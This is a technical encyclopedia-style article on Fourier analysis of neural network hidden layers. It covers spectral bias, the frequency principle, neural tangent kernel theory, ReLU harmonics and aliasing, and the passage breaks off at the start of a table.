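# Frequency-domain analysis of neural network hidden layers

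## What frequency means in a hidden layer

Frequency-domain analysis of hidden layers treats the numbers inside a neural network as a signal and measures how much of their variation is slow and how much is fast. Its basic tool is the Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence of values as a sum of waves. Engineers have long used the transform on sound, images and fluid flow, and researchers now use it inside networks that predict ocean turbulence, classify photographs or add numbers, partly because networks tend to learn slow variation before fast. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) called this tendency spectral bias in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*.

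A neural network passes its input through a chain of layers. The textbook *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) uses the usual definition of a hidden layer, which is any layer other than the input and output. Each unit in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear activation function. The most common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without some nonlinearity, the whole chain would reduce to a single linear function.

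A unit's activation for an input is the number it outputs. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (2021) uses separate symbols for the values before and after the activation function. An analyst should also distinguish the two, because when ReLU clips the lower half off a pure wave, the result contains frequencies that the original wave did not.

Many networks arrange their units in space. In a convolutional layer, all the units of one channel apply the same small grid of weights (a kernel) at different places in the image, and their activations form another grid, called a feature map. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the hidden representation as a stack of these feature maps. The network for two-dimensional turbulence in *Explaining the physics of transfer learning a data-driven subgrid-scale closure* (Subel, Guan and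 colleagues, 2022) has 64 channels in each hidden layer and feature maps of 128 by 128, so one input produces just over a million activations per hidden layer. A language model has a sequence instead of a grid. Its input is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer holds one vector of activations per token.

### The discrete Fourier transform

Take $N$ numbers $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$, evenly spaced along some axis. The discrete Fourier transform compares them with waves that complete 0, 1, 2 and so on up to $N-1$ whole cycles over the sequence:

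$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}, \qquad k = 0, \dots, N-1.$$

Since $e^{-i\theta} = \cos\theta - i\sin\theta$, each coefficient $X_k$ is a complex number made of two sums, one measuring the match with a cosine and the other the match with a sine. The coefficient's length $|X_k|$ is the amplitude, its angle is the phase (where in its cycle the wave starts), and $|X_k|^2$ is the power. The frequency is $k/N$ cycles per step and the period is $N/k$ steps. An inverse transform recovers the original numbers exactly from the coefficients, but not from the power spectrum, because it lacks the phases.

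A small example shows all of this and can be worked by hand. Suppose a unit's activations at eight successive points are 4, 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1.

- For $k=0$ every factor is 1, so $X_0$ is the plain sum, 16.
- For odd $k$ the factor at step $n+4$ is minus the factor at step $n$. The list repeats after four steps, so everything cancels and $X_1 = X_3 = X_5 = X_7 = 0$.
- For $k=2$ the factors run $1, -i, -1, i$ and repeat. Each block of four gives $4 - i - 2 + i = 2$, and two blocks give $X_2 = 4$.
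- For $k=4$ the factors alternate between $1$ and $-1$. Each block gives $4 - 1 + 2 - 1 = 4$, so $X_4 = 8$.
- For $k=6$ the result mirrors $k=2$, and $X_6 = 4$. Real-valued data always produce this mirror image, which is why most plots stop at $N/2$.

Dividing the coefficients by eight turns them back into waves: an average of 2, a cosine of period 4 and height 1 (its coefficient split between $k=2$ and $k=6$), and an alternation of period 2 and height 1. The first activation is then $2+1+1=4$, the second $2+0-1=1$, and the third $2-1+1=2$. The alternation is a harmonic of the slower wave, with twice its frequency. It appears because the pattern repeats every four steps but isn't shaped like a cosine, which is very often true of real activations.

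Starting the same pattern one step later gives 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, and the coefficients become $X_2 = -4i$ and $X_4 = -8$. Both phases change, but the powers stay at 16 and 64. An analyst can therefore use a power spectrum to detect a pattern of period 4 but not to locate its peaks.

The powers add up to 352, which is eight times the sum of the squared activations, 44, as Parseval's theorem requires. We can therefore speak of the share of a layer's variation at a given frequency, usually after setting aside $k=0$, which only records the average. The factor of eight depends on convention. Some papers put $1/\sqrt{N}$ in front of the sum, which makes the powers add up to 44, so raw powers from two papers may not be comparable.

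Sorting these eight numbers gives 4, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1. The activations and the total power are the same, but the power at $k=4$ falls from 64 to zero, and the power at $k=1$ rises from zero to about 34. A set of activations has frequencies only when it has an order, so the claim that a layer is "high-frequency" is incomplete unless it names the axis, such as per pixel, per token, per unit of brightness, or per integer.

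### Across inputs and within an input

Nearly every axis in the literature belongs to one of two families, and confusing them is probably the commonest mistake in the subject.

Frequency across inputs describes how fast a unit's activation changes as the input changes. In *Frequency Principle*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) call the corresponding property of a whole network response frequency. Their example is a classifier that tells handwritten zeros from ones by mapping 784 pixel values to one number. The frequency along the $i$-th coordinate measures how quickly that number changes with the brightness of pixel $i$. A full transform would need samples throughout the 784-dimensional input space. Even two brightness levels per pixel make $2^{784}$ (about $10^{236}$) images, so in practice analysts transform along a chosen line through the space.

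*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) measures how a network's outputs vary along the straight line between two real photographs, $\mathbf{X}_0$ and $\mathbf{X}_1$. It records the network's class probabilities at the blended images $\mathbf{X}_\lambda = \lambda \mathbf{X}_1 + (1-\lambda)\mathbf{X}_0$, typically 50 to 100 of them, evenly spaced, and takes the Fourier transform of the resulting sequence. Applying the same procedure to a hidden unit's activation would give that unit's spectrum across inputs.

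Sometimes the inputs have a natural order. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took the discrete Fourier transform over $n$ of a language model's representations $e(n)$ of the integers from 0 to 999. They used the sum given earlier, with $e(n)$ in place of $x_n$ and a factor of $1/\sqrt{N}$ in front. Since $e(n)$ is a vector, the power at a frequency $\nu = k/N$ is the sum of the powers of its coordinates. A Fourier spike at period $T$ is a visible peak in power at $\nu = 1/T$ compared with the neighbouring frequencies. Fu and colleagues analysed token embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up before its first layer, but the same sum applies to the activations of any layer.

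Frequency within an input describes how activations vary across the positions of a single, fixed input. Subel and colleagues took Fourier spectra of their 128-by-128 feature maps, where low frequencies correspond to large structures in the flow and high frequencies to small ones. In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (2022), Park and Kim analyzed the feature maps of vision transformers, a type of image classifier that alternates self-attention layers with another kind of layer. They found that the self-attention layers, which average over positions, generally reduce the high-frequency part of the feature maps, while the other layers amplify it.

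Text has positions too. Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, took one neuron of the language model BERT at a time and treated its activations on successive tokens as the signal. A neuron that changes from word to word has high frequency, and one that drifts over a whole document has low frequency. They used a close relative of the Fourier transform, the discrete cosine transform:

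$$C_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\frac{\pi k\,(2n+1)}{2N}.$$

All its coefficients are real numbers, but its index counts half cycles, so the period is $2N/k$ rather than $N/k$. For index 8 in a text of 512 tokens, the formula gives a period of 128 tokens. The paper gives 32 because it doubles the index instead of halving it.

"Period 10" means ten consecutive integers in Fu and colleagues' work but would mean ten tokens of running text in Tamkin and colleagues', so the two periods are unrelated.

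The two families can give very different results for the same network. Suppose a one-layer network copies its input image, which has vertical stripes one pixel wide that alternate between brightness 1 and 0. The feature map is the same set of stripes, so its frequency within the input is the highest the grid allows, one cycle every two pixels. If the input instead varies, with the picture fading in from black, the activation of a unit under a bright stripe rises linearly from 0 to 1, and that of a unit under a dark stripe stays at 0. Because the map from input to output is linear, activations change linearly along any straight path between two images and don't oscillate.

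Conversely, a layer's outputs can vary rapidly with the input but not at all across the feature map. Suppose every unit outputs $1 + \cos(2\pi \cdot 20\,b)$, where $b$ is the average brightness of the whole image. For any one image, all the units have the same output, so the feature map is flat and has only the zero frequency. As the brightness rises from 0 to 1, each unit's output goes through twenty cycles.

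When the striped picture slides sideways one pixel at a time, the copying unit does alternate between 1 and 0, even though the network is still linear. The unit's output alternates only because its input does. A frequency across inputs therefore depends on both the unit and the path through the inputs, so analysts who report one should state which path they used.

He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, complain that misconceptions about the two kinds of frequency are widespread. The rule that networks learn low frequencies first, they point out, concerns frequency across inputs. Which spatial frequencies of an image a network learns first depends on the dataset. Low spatial frequencies usually dominate natural images, so mistakenly applying the rule to spatial frequencies often gives the right answer, which has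 probably helped the misconception persist.

The Fourier transform can be applied to weights as well as activations. *Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning for data-driven subgrid-scale models* (Darman, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) computes both kinds of spectrum for a nine-layer convolutional network that predicts the effect of ocean eddies too small for a simulation's grid. A kernel's spectrum shows which spatial frequencies the kernel lets through. It doesn't depend on the input, whereas an activation spectrum depends on both the input and every layer before it.

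### The other meaning of "spectral"

Machine learning also uses "spectrum" for the eigenvalues or singular values of a matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a square matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged, and singular values play a similar role for matrices of any shape. If a layer's activations are arranged in a table with one row per input and one column per unit, the table's singular values describe how its variation is spread over different directions in the space of units. Shuffling the rows leaves every singular value the same but changes the Fourier spectrum down the columns, as it did for the eight sorted numbers.

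Some papers use both kinds of spectrum, the Fourier spectrum and the eigenvalues or singular values of a matrix. For example, He and colleagues take a matrix whose rows are the average images of each class, compute its singular vectors, and Fourier transform those vectors to find the dataset's dominant spatial frequencies. Fu and colleagues compare a Fourier power spectrum with the eigenvalues of a matrix that measures scatter between groups of numbers relative to scatter within each group, and find that the power spectrum does not determine the eigenvalues. The two kinds coincide when a single-channel convolution with edges that wrap around is written as one large matrix, because the matrix's eigenvalues are the Fourier coefficients of the kernel. Elsewhere in this subject, "spectrum" on its own means the Fourier kind, as does "spectral" in "spectral bias".

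### Present, readable, used

Two further tools, linear probes and ablations, come from outside Fourier analysis. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that an analyst trains to predict a property from a layer's activations while the network stays fixed. Fu and colleagues, for instance, trained probes to predict a number's residue class, its remainder on division by $T$, from the vector $e(n)$. In an ablation, the analyst removes a component of the activations or weights and measures how the output changes. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) defines low-pass and high-pass filters for this purpose. Each filter removes one part of the frequency range from a module's contribution to the language model's scores for possible answers.

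With these an analyst can study which frequencies are present in a layer, which can be read out, and which the network uses. A power spectrum shows which are present. Finding out which can be read out takes a probe, because power alone is a poor guide. Fu and colleagues trained a Transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text. The LSTM ended up with more power at period 10, yet a linear probe could recover the last digit well from the Transformer and no better than chance from the LSTM. To find out whether the network uses a frequency, the analyst has to remove it and see whether the output gets worse. A successful probe can't settle this, because the analyst trained the probe, and the later layers may use something else.

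## Why networks fit low frequencies first

Interest in the frequencies inside networks grew out of experiments on their outputs. In 2018, two groups independently trained networks on functions with known frequencies and tracked the Fourier transform of the output during training. Both found that the networks fit low frequencies first. Xu and colleagues named this the frequency principle, Rahaman and colleagues named it spectral bias, and researchers use the two terms interchangeably. In both, frequency always means frequency across inputs.

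### The founding experiments

Rahaman and colleagues built their main target from ten sine waves with random phases $\varphi_i$:

$$\lambda(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} A_i \sin(2\pi k_i z + \varphi_i), \qquad k_i = 5, 10, \dots, 50.$$

They sampled it at 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, so that even the fastest wave had four samples per cycle, and trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units to reproduce the values. They trained it for 80,000 steps with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. Every step used all 200 points, which removed the randomness of small batches. Every 100 steps, they took the discrete Fourier transform of the output and divided its magnitude at each frequency $k_i$ by the target amplitude $A_i$. A ratio near 1 means the network has reached the right amplitude at that frequency, though the ratio ignores phase.

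Averaged over ten runs, the ratios rose in order of frequency, lowest first. The waves had equal amplitudes, so each contributed equally to the error. In a second version, the amplitudes increased from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, so the fastest wave contributed a hundred times as much squared error as the slowest at the start. The network still fitted the slow waves first, whereas a procedure that always reduced the largest error first would have started with the fastest wave, at 50 cycles.

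Xu and colleagues extended the observation to image classifiers. They projected the images onto the direction along which the dataset varies most and computed the error at each frequency along it. They also used a Gaussian filter to split the labels into a part that varies smoothly over the input space and a remainder, and the networks matched the smooth part sooner.

Rahaman and colleagues also tested how robust each frequency in a trained network's output is to changes in the parameters. They moved all the parameters a set distance in a random direction, recomputed the spectrum of the output, and averaged the results over 100 such directions. The high frequencies were much less robust than the low ones. They interpret this to mean that high frequencies require many parameters to be finely tuned to one another, so the settings that produce them occupy a small volume of the parameter space.

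Their experiment on handwritten digits was less direct, because a full Fourier transform over 784 pixel values is infeasible. They took two classes of digit, labelled them 0 and 1, and added to each label a noise term $\beta \sin(k\|\mathbf{x}\|)$, a wave that varies with distance from the origin of the input space. They trained on the noisy labels and measured the error on clean ones. Low-frequency noise raised the error substantially. High-frequency noise hardly affected the lowest error, which the network reached early in training before the error rose again. In a variant of the experiment, they built the noise from a family of functions ordered from smooth to rough. The network matched the clean labels at around the 200th iteration, then got worse as it fit the rough noise. The order they had found in one dimension therefore appears to hold for real images too, which gives one reason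 why stopping training early can help.

### The shape of the data

The same paper contains a complication that later summaries often leave out. Rahaman and colleagues placed the sampled points on a curve in the plane,

$$\gamma_L(z) = \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2\pi L z\right)(\cos 2\pi z,\ \sin 2\pi z),$$

which is a circle for $L = 0$ and a flower with $L$ petals otherwise. The target was again a sum of ten waves in $z$, now with 20 to 200 cycles around the curve, and the network received the two plane coordinates instead of $z$. They compared $L = 0$, 4, 10 and 16. As the number of petals grew, the preference for low frequencies weakened and the whole task became easier. The pattern was the same when they asked the network only to classify points by whether a wave of 50 to 400 cycles was above or below a threshold.

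On a flower-shaped curve with 20 petals, the distance from the centre is $1 + \frac{1}{2}\sin(2\pi \cdot 20 z)$, which goes through 20 cycles in one trip round the curve. But as a function on the plane, distance from the centre is a cone, which doesn't oscillate. A network can therefore fit a 20-cycle wave on this curve with a function that varies slowly in its input coordinates. It can't use distance this way on the circle, where every point is at distance 1. In general, the frequency along the curve equals the frequency in the plane multiplied by the curve's speed in the direction in which the function varies.

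"Low" frequency therefore means low in the network's input coordinates. Knowing how fast a target changes along the data isn't enough to predict when a network will fit it.

### How a ReLU network's spectrum decays

One explanation starts from the functions that a ReLU network can produce. Each pattern of active and inactive units corresponds to one region of input space, where the network computes a linear function plus a constant. With a single input, the graph of the output is a chain of straight segments, and the kinks where they join are enough to determine the output's Fourier transform.

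1. The slope is constant on each segment and jumps by some amount $s_j$ at the kink at $x_j$.
2. Differentiating a second time leaves only a spike of size $s_j$ at each kink. The Fourier transform of such a spike is $s_j e^{-i\omega x_j}$, which has the same size at every frequency.
3. Each differentiation multiplies a Fourier transform by $i\omega$, so undoing both of them divides by $(i\omega)^2 = -\omega^2$.

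Here $\omega = 2\pi k$ is the angular frequency. For any $\omega$ other than zero, the result is

$$\tilde f(\omega) = -\frac{1}{\omega^2}\sum_j s_j\, e^{-i\omega x_j}, \qquad |\tilde f(\omega)| \le \frac{1}{\omega^2}\sum_j |s_j|.$$

Rahaman and colleagues proved the corresponding result for any number of inputs $d$. The regions are then solids with flat faces, and the rate of decay depends on direction. The decay is as slow as $\omega^{-2}$ in directions perpendicular to the faces between regions, but follows $\omega^{-(d+1)}$ in almost every other direction.

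The numerator matters as much as the power of $\omega$. It can be as large as the number of linear regions times the network's steepest slope, so the network can represent high frequencies, but it needs steeper slopes to represent them at the same amplitude. A sine of amplitude 1 with 5 cycles per unit has a maximum slope of $2\pi \cdot 5 \approx 31$, and one with 50 cycles has a maximum slope of about 314. A network's slope can't exceed the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices, where the spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. Gradient descent changes the weights gradually, so the network tends to learn steep functions late. In the sum-of-sines experiment, Rahaman and colleagues found that the norms grew as the network fitted the higher frequencies.

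The same product shows why depth helps. A network with six hidden layers has seven weight matrices, and a geometric mean norm of 2.3 is enough to allow a slope of 314. With two matrices, the mean would have to be nearly 18.

They also showed that when a parameter changes during training, the resulting change in $\tilde f(\omega)$ decays at most one power of $\omega$ more slowly than $\tilde f(\omega)$ itself. With one input, the change decays as $1/\omega$. The formula above confirms this, because the effect of shifting a kink sideways is found by differentiating $e^{-i\omega x_j}$ with respect to $x_j$, which brings down one factor of $\omega$. A step of gradient descent therefore has less effect on the high frequencies of the output than on the low ones.

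These are upper bounds for large $\omega$, and they don't predict how long a network takes to fit a given frequency. *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes* (Wang and Gu, 2026) makes this point about all arguments based on Fourier decay. The arguments describe gradients or changes during training, whereas the experiments measure the time until the error at a given frequency drops below some threshold.

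### The neural tangent kernel

To get times, theorists use the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. For a network $f$ with parameters $\theta$, it is

$$K(x, x') = \left\langle \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta},\ \frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta} \right\rangle,$$

and it measures how far a training step that corrects the output at $x'$ also moves the output at $x$. In an extremely wide network, each weight moves so little during training that $K$ stays practically constant, and this makes the whole course of training solvable.

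Write $r_i = f(x_i) - y_i$ for the error on the $i$-th training point and take the loss $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i r_i^2$. In continuous time, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters at the rate $-\eta \sum_j r_j\, \partial f(x_j)/\partial\theta$. By the chain rule, the errors then change at the rate

$$\frac{dr_i}{dt} = -\eta \sum_j H_{ij}\, r_j, \qquad H_{ij} = K(x_i, x_j).$$

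The matrix $H$ is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_k$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_k$. If we write the error as a sum of these eigenvectors with coefficients $c_k$, the equations separate, and each coefficient shrinks on its own:

$$c_k(t) = c_k(0)\, e^{-\eta \lambda_k t}.$$

A component shrinks to 5% of its initial size in time $\ln 20/(\eta\lambda_k)$, or about $3/(\eta\lambda_k)$. A component with half the eigenvalue takes twice as long.

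Frequency enters the derivation through the training inputs. Suppose that they are evenly spaced around a circle and that the kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs. Then each row of $H$ is a shifted copy of the row above, so $H$ is the matrix of a convolution that wraps around. Its eigenvectors are sines and cosines, and $\lambda_k$ is the kernel's Fourier coefficient at frequency $k$. If $\lambda_k$ falls as $1/k^2$, the component at frequency 8 has an eigenvalue 64 times smaller than the component at frequency 1, so it takes 64 times as long to fit.

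Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, derived the $1/k^2$ law, and they did so for a rather special case. The network has two layers and ReLU units, the inputs lie uniformly on a circle, the loss is squared error, and training changes only the first layer, while the output weights keep their initial values of plus or minus one. Even then the law holds only for large $k$. Up to a common factor, the exact eigenvalues are

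$$\lambda_1 = 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{8}, \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{k^2+1}{(k^2-1)^2}\ \ (k \ge 2 \text{ even}), \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{1}{k^2}\ \ (k \ge 3 \text{ odd}).$$

These give 2.23 at frequency 1 and 0.0164 at frequency 8, so frequency 8 takes about 136 times as long to fit as frequency 1. The simple rule gives 64. Between frequencies 8 and 64 the ratio is 67, which is much closer to the rule.

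The width condition is also severe. In the theorem the derivation relies on, the required number of hidden units grows with the seventh power of the number of training points. For 1,001 points, this factor alone is about $10^{21}$, and the theorem includes others.

Basri and colleagues tested the law with 1,001 points and at most 4,000 units, and it held up surprisingly well. They trained networks on single frequencies, counted the steps until the error fell to 5%, and fitted a power of $k$ to the counts. The exponent was 1.94 for the two-layer network that the theory describes, 1.94 for a network with five hidden layers, and 2.11 for a residual network (one in which each block adds its input to its output) with ten hidden layers. The data for the deep networks still lay on a circle, placed at a random angle in a 30-dimensional space. The $k^2$ rule therefore describes simple networks fairly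 well even far beyond the conditions of its proof, provided that the data are this regular.

The gap widens in higher dimensions. For inputs spread uniformly over the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, the learning time grows as $k^d$, so doubling the frequency multiplies the time by $2^d$. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (Basri, Galun and colleagues, 2020) computed the kernel eigenvalues of deep fully connected networks and found the same growth at high frequencies, although deeper networks seemed to learn the lower frequencies faster than shallow ones. Real images occupy a small and very uneven part of their input space. If 784-pixel images were instead spread uniformly over the sphere, all but the slowest variation would take too long to learn in practice. The flower experiment shows how much uneven data can change the learning time.

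Researchers still dispute whether the kernel describes ordinary networks. The mathematics is exact for an idealised network, but only experiments can show how closely it matches a real one. Theorists call the regime in which weights barely move "lazy training". In several comparisons, kernel models have done somewhat worse than the networks they stand in for.

### Conditions and exceptions

The usual order can fail even on the circle. Basri and colleagues proved in 2019 that a two-layer ReLU network can't represent odd frequencies from 3 upwards if its units have no bias terms (constants added to their weighted sums). ReLU is half of $z + |z|$. Without a bias term, $z$ is a plain wave of frequency 1 on the circle, and $|z|$ repeats every half turn, so it contains only even frequencies. Any sum of these units has the same limitation. When they fitted a network of 2,000 units without bias terms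 to 51 samples of $\cos 3\theta$, it matched every sample by combining even frequencies but was badly wrong between the samples. The same kind of network fitted $\cos 4\theta$ without trouble. Frequency 3 is therefore impossible for this architecture even though frequency 4 is easy, because of a design detail that most people would regard as minor.

The effect of the activation function depends on the size of the weights. The theoretical analysis by Xu and colleagues covers tanh networks with one hidden layer and small input weights. The restriction to small weights matters because the Fourier transform of $\tanh(wx)$ falls off as $e^{-\pi\omega/(2|w|)}$. Each extra unit of angular frequency divides the transform by about 4.8 when $w = 1$, but by only 1.17 when $w = 10$. Large weights therefore remove most of a tanh network's built-in bias toward low frequencies.

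In ReLU networks, the size of the weights limits the slope of the learned function, and so limits how well the network can fit high frequencies. Rahaman and colleagues trained networks on a single narrow spike, whose spectrum is equally strong at every frequency, and varied one property at a time. More depth clearly helped the networks fit high frequencies, while more width helped much less. A tight cap on the size of individual weights prevented the networks from fitting high frequencies at all, as the slope limit would suggest.

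In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied untrained networks. They drew the weights at random and measured how complex the resulting functions were, using Fourier analysis among other methods. Random ReLU networks mostly produced low-frequency functions over a wide range of weight sizes. With other activation functions, such as tanh or sine, larger weights gave higher frequencies, and the researchers could build architectures that favour almost any level of complexity. Residual connections and layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard range, pushed towards simple functions. They concluded that networks have no inherent preference for simplicity, and that the familiar preference comes from popular components. This matters for the explanations above because the bias can be present or absent before training, depending on the architecture,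 so gradient descent doesn't account for all of it.

A smooth activation function can still improve accuracy. Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I Introduction and Applications*, used small networks to reconstruct functions from theoretical physics, given only a symmetry condition, the behaviour at one end of the interval and a single known value. Infinitely many functions meet these conditions, but the trained networks came within a few percent of the correct ones. The paper attributes this to spectral bias and to the unusual smoothness of the correct functions. Replacing tanh or GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) with ReLU made the results less smooth and less accurate. This is consistent with the findings on random networks, since a ReLU network can have most of its power at low frequencies and still have a long, weak tail of high ones.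 The tail arises because every kink contributes to the $1/\omega^2$ term.

When training data are unevenly spread, how fast a network learns a given frequency depends on the local data density. In their 2020 paper, Basri and colleagues solved the kernel problem on a circle divided into regions of constant density $p$. The eigenvectors are still waves, but within each region their frequency is proportional to $\sqrt{p}$. A network therefore learns waves of twice the frequency at the same speed where the data are four times as dense. The time needed to learn a single frequency $k$ everywhere grows as $k^2/p^*$, where $p^*$ is the lowest density. In one of their demonstrations, the network needed 40 epochs (passes through the data) to fit the low-frequency part of the target in the sparse region. By then it had fitted most of the high-frequency part in the dense region. If the high-frequency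 part is noise, stopping early enough to avoid fitting it in the dense region leaves the low-frequency part poorly fitted in the sparse region.

That proof requires the density to be constant within each region. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) gives a different proof for nonuniform data, using a numerical integration rule that depends on where the data points lie. The paper starts from the observation that most real datasets are highly clustered, and that people had seen the bias on such data but had no theory for it.

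The order in which a network fits frequencies depends on the loss function, which can reverse it, and on the hidden units. In *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures*, Dolean (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer whose units stay fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. The learning rates are then the eigenvalues of a matrix of overlaps between the units. An ordinary ReLU unit is active everywhere on one side of its kink, so the units overlap heavily and the eigenvalues spread over a huge range. Dolean multiplied each unit by a hat-shaped weight that is zero outside a short interval. For networks of the same size, this reduced the ratio between the fastest and slowest learning rates from 190,000 to 4.5, which nearly removes spectral bias for ordinary regression. The effect persisted when training also adjusted the hidden units.

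Dolean then replaced squared error in the function with squared error in its slope, a loss that arises when networks are used to solve differential equations. A wave's slope is proportional to its frequency, so this loss gives high-frequency errors much more weight. With it, the gated network learned high frequencies first, and the spread of rates again grew with the size of the network. Whether a network learns low frequencies first therefore depends on the loss as well as the architecture.

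Wang and Gu work with an even simpler model, a weighted sum of fixed functions of any kind. For each frequency they define a capacity between 0 and 1, the share of a wave's power that the fixed functions can represent, and a speed, the average learning rate of the part they can represent. The product of the two determines how strongly each training step corrects an error at that frequency. If a high frequency is still missing late in training, the model may need more time or may be unable to represent it, and the error curve alone may not show which. A further term accounts for leakage, because errors at one frequency generally affect the others unless the waves are eigenvectors, as they are on the evenly sampled circle.

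Their general principle is that, when training starts from zero and the spectra of the target and basis functions decay suitably, the learned share of the target's amplitude at every point in training tends to zero as frequency increases. But they prove a definite order of convergence only for pairs of frequencies that meet certain conditions, and they state that lower frequencies do not always converge faster.

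Zhai (2025), in *Is the Frequency Principle Always Valid?*, argues that the principle is a tendency that the initial errors can reverse. This argument depends largely on measuring speed as an absolute rate of change. In the idealised case where frequency 8 has an eigenvalue 64 times smaller than frequency 1, suppose its initial error is 100 times larger. The error at frequency 8 then falls about 1.6 times as fast at first in absolute terms, but still takes 64 times as long to shrink to 5% of its initial value. This is a violation by Zhai's definition, but not by the kernel theory's measure, which is the time an error takes to shrink by a given fraction. The derivation also calls for caution because it gives a ReLU unit without a bias term some strength at odd frequencies from 3 upwards, where the proof by Basri and colleagues gives exactly zero.

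### From outputs to hidden layers

All this work concerns the network's output as a function of its input. Because the output has a target, an experimenter can compute the error at each frequency and see which error vanishes first. Hidden units have no target, so researchers who have studied the principle layer by layer have had to choose something else to measure in order to say that a hidden layer "learns low frequencies first".

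The results give good reasons to examine the hidden layers. A deep network's output can vary steeply only if its weight matrices together supply the slope, and the norms of those matrices grow during training as the high-frequency components appear. This raises the question of which layers supply the slope, and when. Kernel theory can't be used to answer this, because it assumes that the weights barely move and that the hidden activations therefore stay close to their values at random initialization. The theory becomes less accurate as the hidden layers learn more.

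As He and colleagues point out, the principle concerns frequency across inputs. A feature map full of coarse shapes is therefore not evidence of spectral bias.

Even for frequencies across inputs, the output and the hidden layer can have very different spectra. Suppose a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer is trained until its output closely matches a sine wave with 50 cycles. Each hidden unit's activation is still zero on one side of its kink and linear on the other, so its spectrum falls smoothly, with no spike at 50 cycles. Yet a linear probe can recover the 50-cycle wave from the hidden layer as accurately as the network produces it, because the network's output layer is itself a linear probe.

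## Computing a layer's spectrum step by step

To compute a layer's spectrum, an analyst has to state the question, choose an axis, sample it evenly, record the activations, remove the mean and any trend, transform each unit, combine the units, normalise, and compare the result with a baseline. The transform takes one line of code. Most mistakes come from the other steps, and several of these mistakes produce false peaks that look like real findings.

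### Question, axis and samples

A usable question specifies a layer, an axis and a comparison. For example, one can ask whether the share of the second layer's power above 0.25 cycles per pixel rises during training, where the unit indicates a spatial axis. Asking only whether the second layer contains high frequencies is not useful, because every layer has some power at every frequency.

The number and spacing of the samples determine which frequencies the analyst can measure. With $N$ samples a distance $\Delta$ apart, the lowest frequency above zero is $1/(N\Delta)$ and the highest is $1/(2\Delta)$, the Nyquist frequency. If image brightness goes from 0 to 1 in 100 steps of 0.01, the spectrum covers 1 to 50 cycles per unit of brightness. The analyst can measure lower frequencies by sampling a longer span and higher ones by spacing the samples more closely.

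In *On the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, Mehmeti-Göpel (2024) took the Fourier transform along an unusual axis. He kept the input fixed, moved the network's weights along a random line, and transformed the output along that line. In a 50-layer ReLU network, the paths were rough before training and seemed to become smooth within a few steps. He warns that the usual pitfalls of sampling apply, and that it is hard to tell whether a path is really smooth or the sampled stretch is too short to show its oscillations. Paths through input space raise the same doubt. A simple check is to repeat the measurement with twice the span and the same spacing. A real oscillation keeps the same frequency per unit length, but its index $k$ doubles.

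### Before or after the nonlinearity

The next choice is whether to record each unit's value before or after its activation function. The value before it is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so its spectrum shows which frequencies the weights have selected. The value after it is what the next layer receives. Recording both adds little overhead, and the difference between the two spectra shows what the activation function has added.

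It adds a good deal. Take a unit whose input is a pure wave with three cycles over 16 samples, $x_n = \cos(2\pi \cdot 3n/16)$ for $n = 0, \dots, 15$. ReLU replaces the negative half of the wave with zeros, and to two decimals the activations are

$$1,\ 0.38,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.92,\ 0.71,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.71,\ 0.92,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.38.$$

Electrical engineers know this operation as half-wave rectification, and LNTwww's *Exercise 2.5* derives its Fourier series for a sine. For a cosine of height 1 with angle $\theta$, the series becomes

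$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta) = \frac{1}{\pi} + \frac{1}{2}\cos\theta + \frac{2}{3\pi}\cos 2\theta - \frac{2}{15\pi}\cos 4\theta + \frac{2}{35\pi}\cos 6\theta - \dots$$

ReLU halves the height of the original wave and adds a constant and all the even harmonics. Each even harmonic $h$ has height $2/(\pi(h^2-1))$. Since $\theta$ completes three cycles over the sample, the second harmonic has frequency 6, the fourth 12 and the sixth 18.

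But 16 samples can only show frequencies up to 8. At whole-number steps, a wave with 12 cycles takes exactly the same values as one with 4, since $\cos(2\pi \cdot 12n/16) = \cos(2\pi n - 2\pi \cdot 4n/16)$. The transform therefore reports the fourth harmonic at frequency 4. This is aliasing, or folding. A frequency above $N/2$ appears at its distance from the nearest multiple of $N$, so 18 appears at 2, and 24 at 8. The full result, with the constant left out, is:

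| Frequency | Power before ReLU | Power after ReLU | Share of variation after ReLU | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
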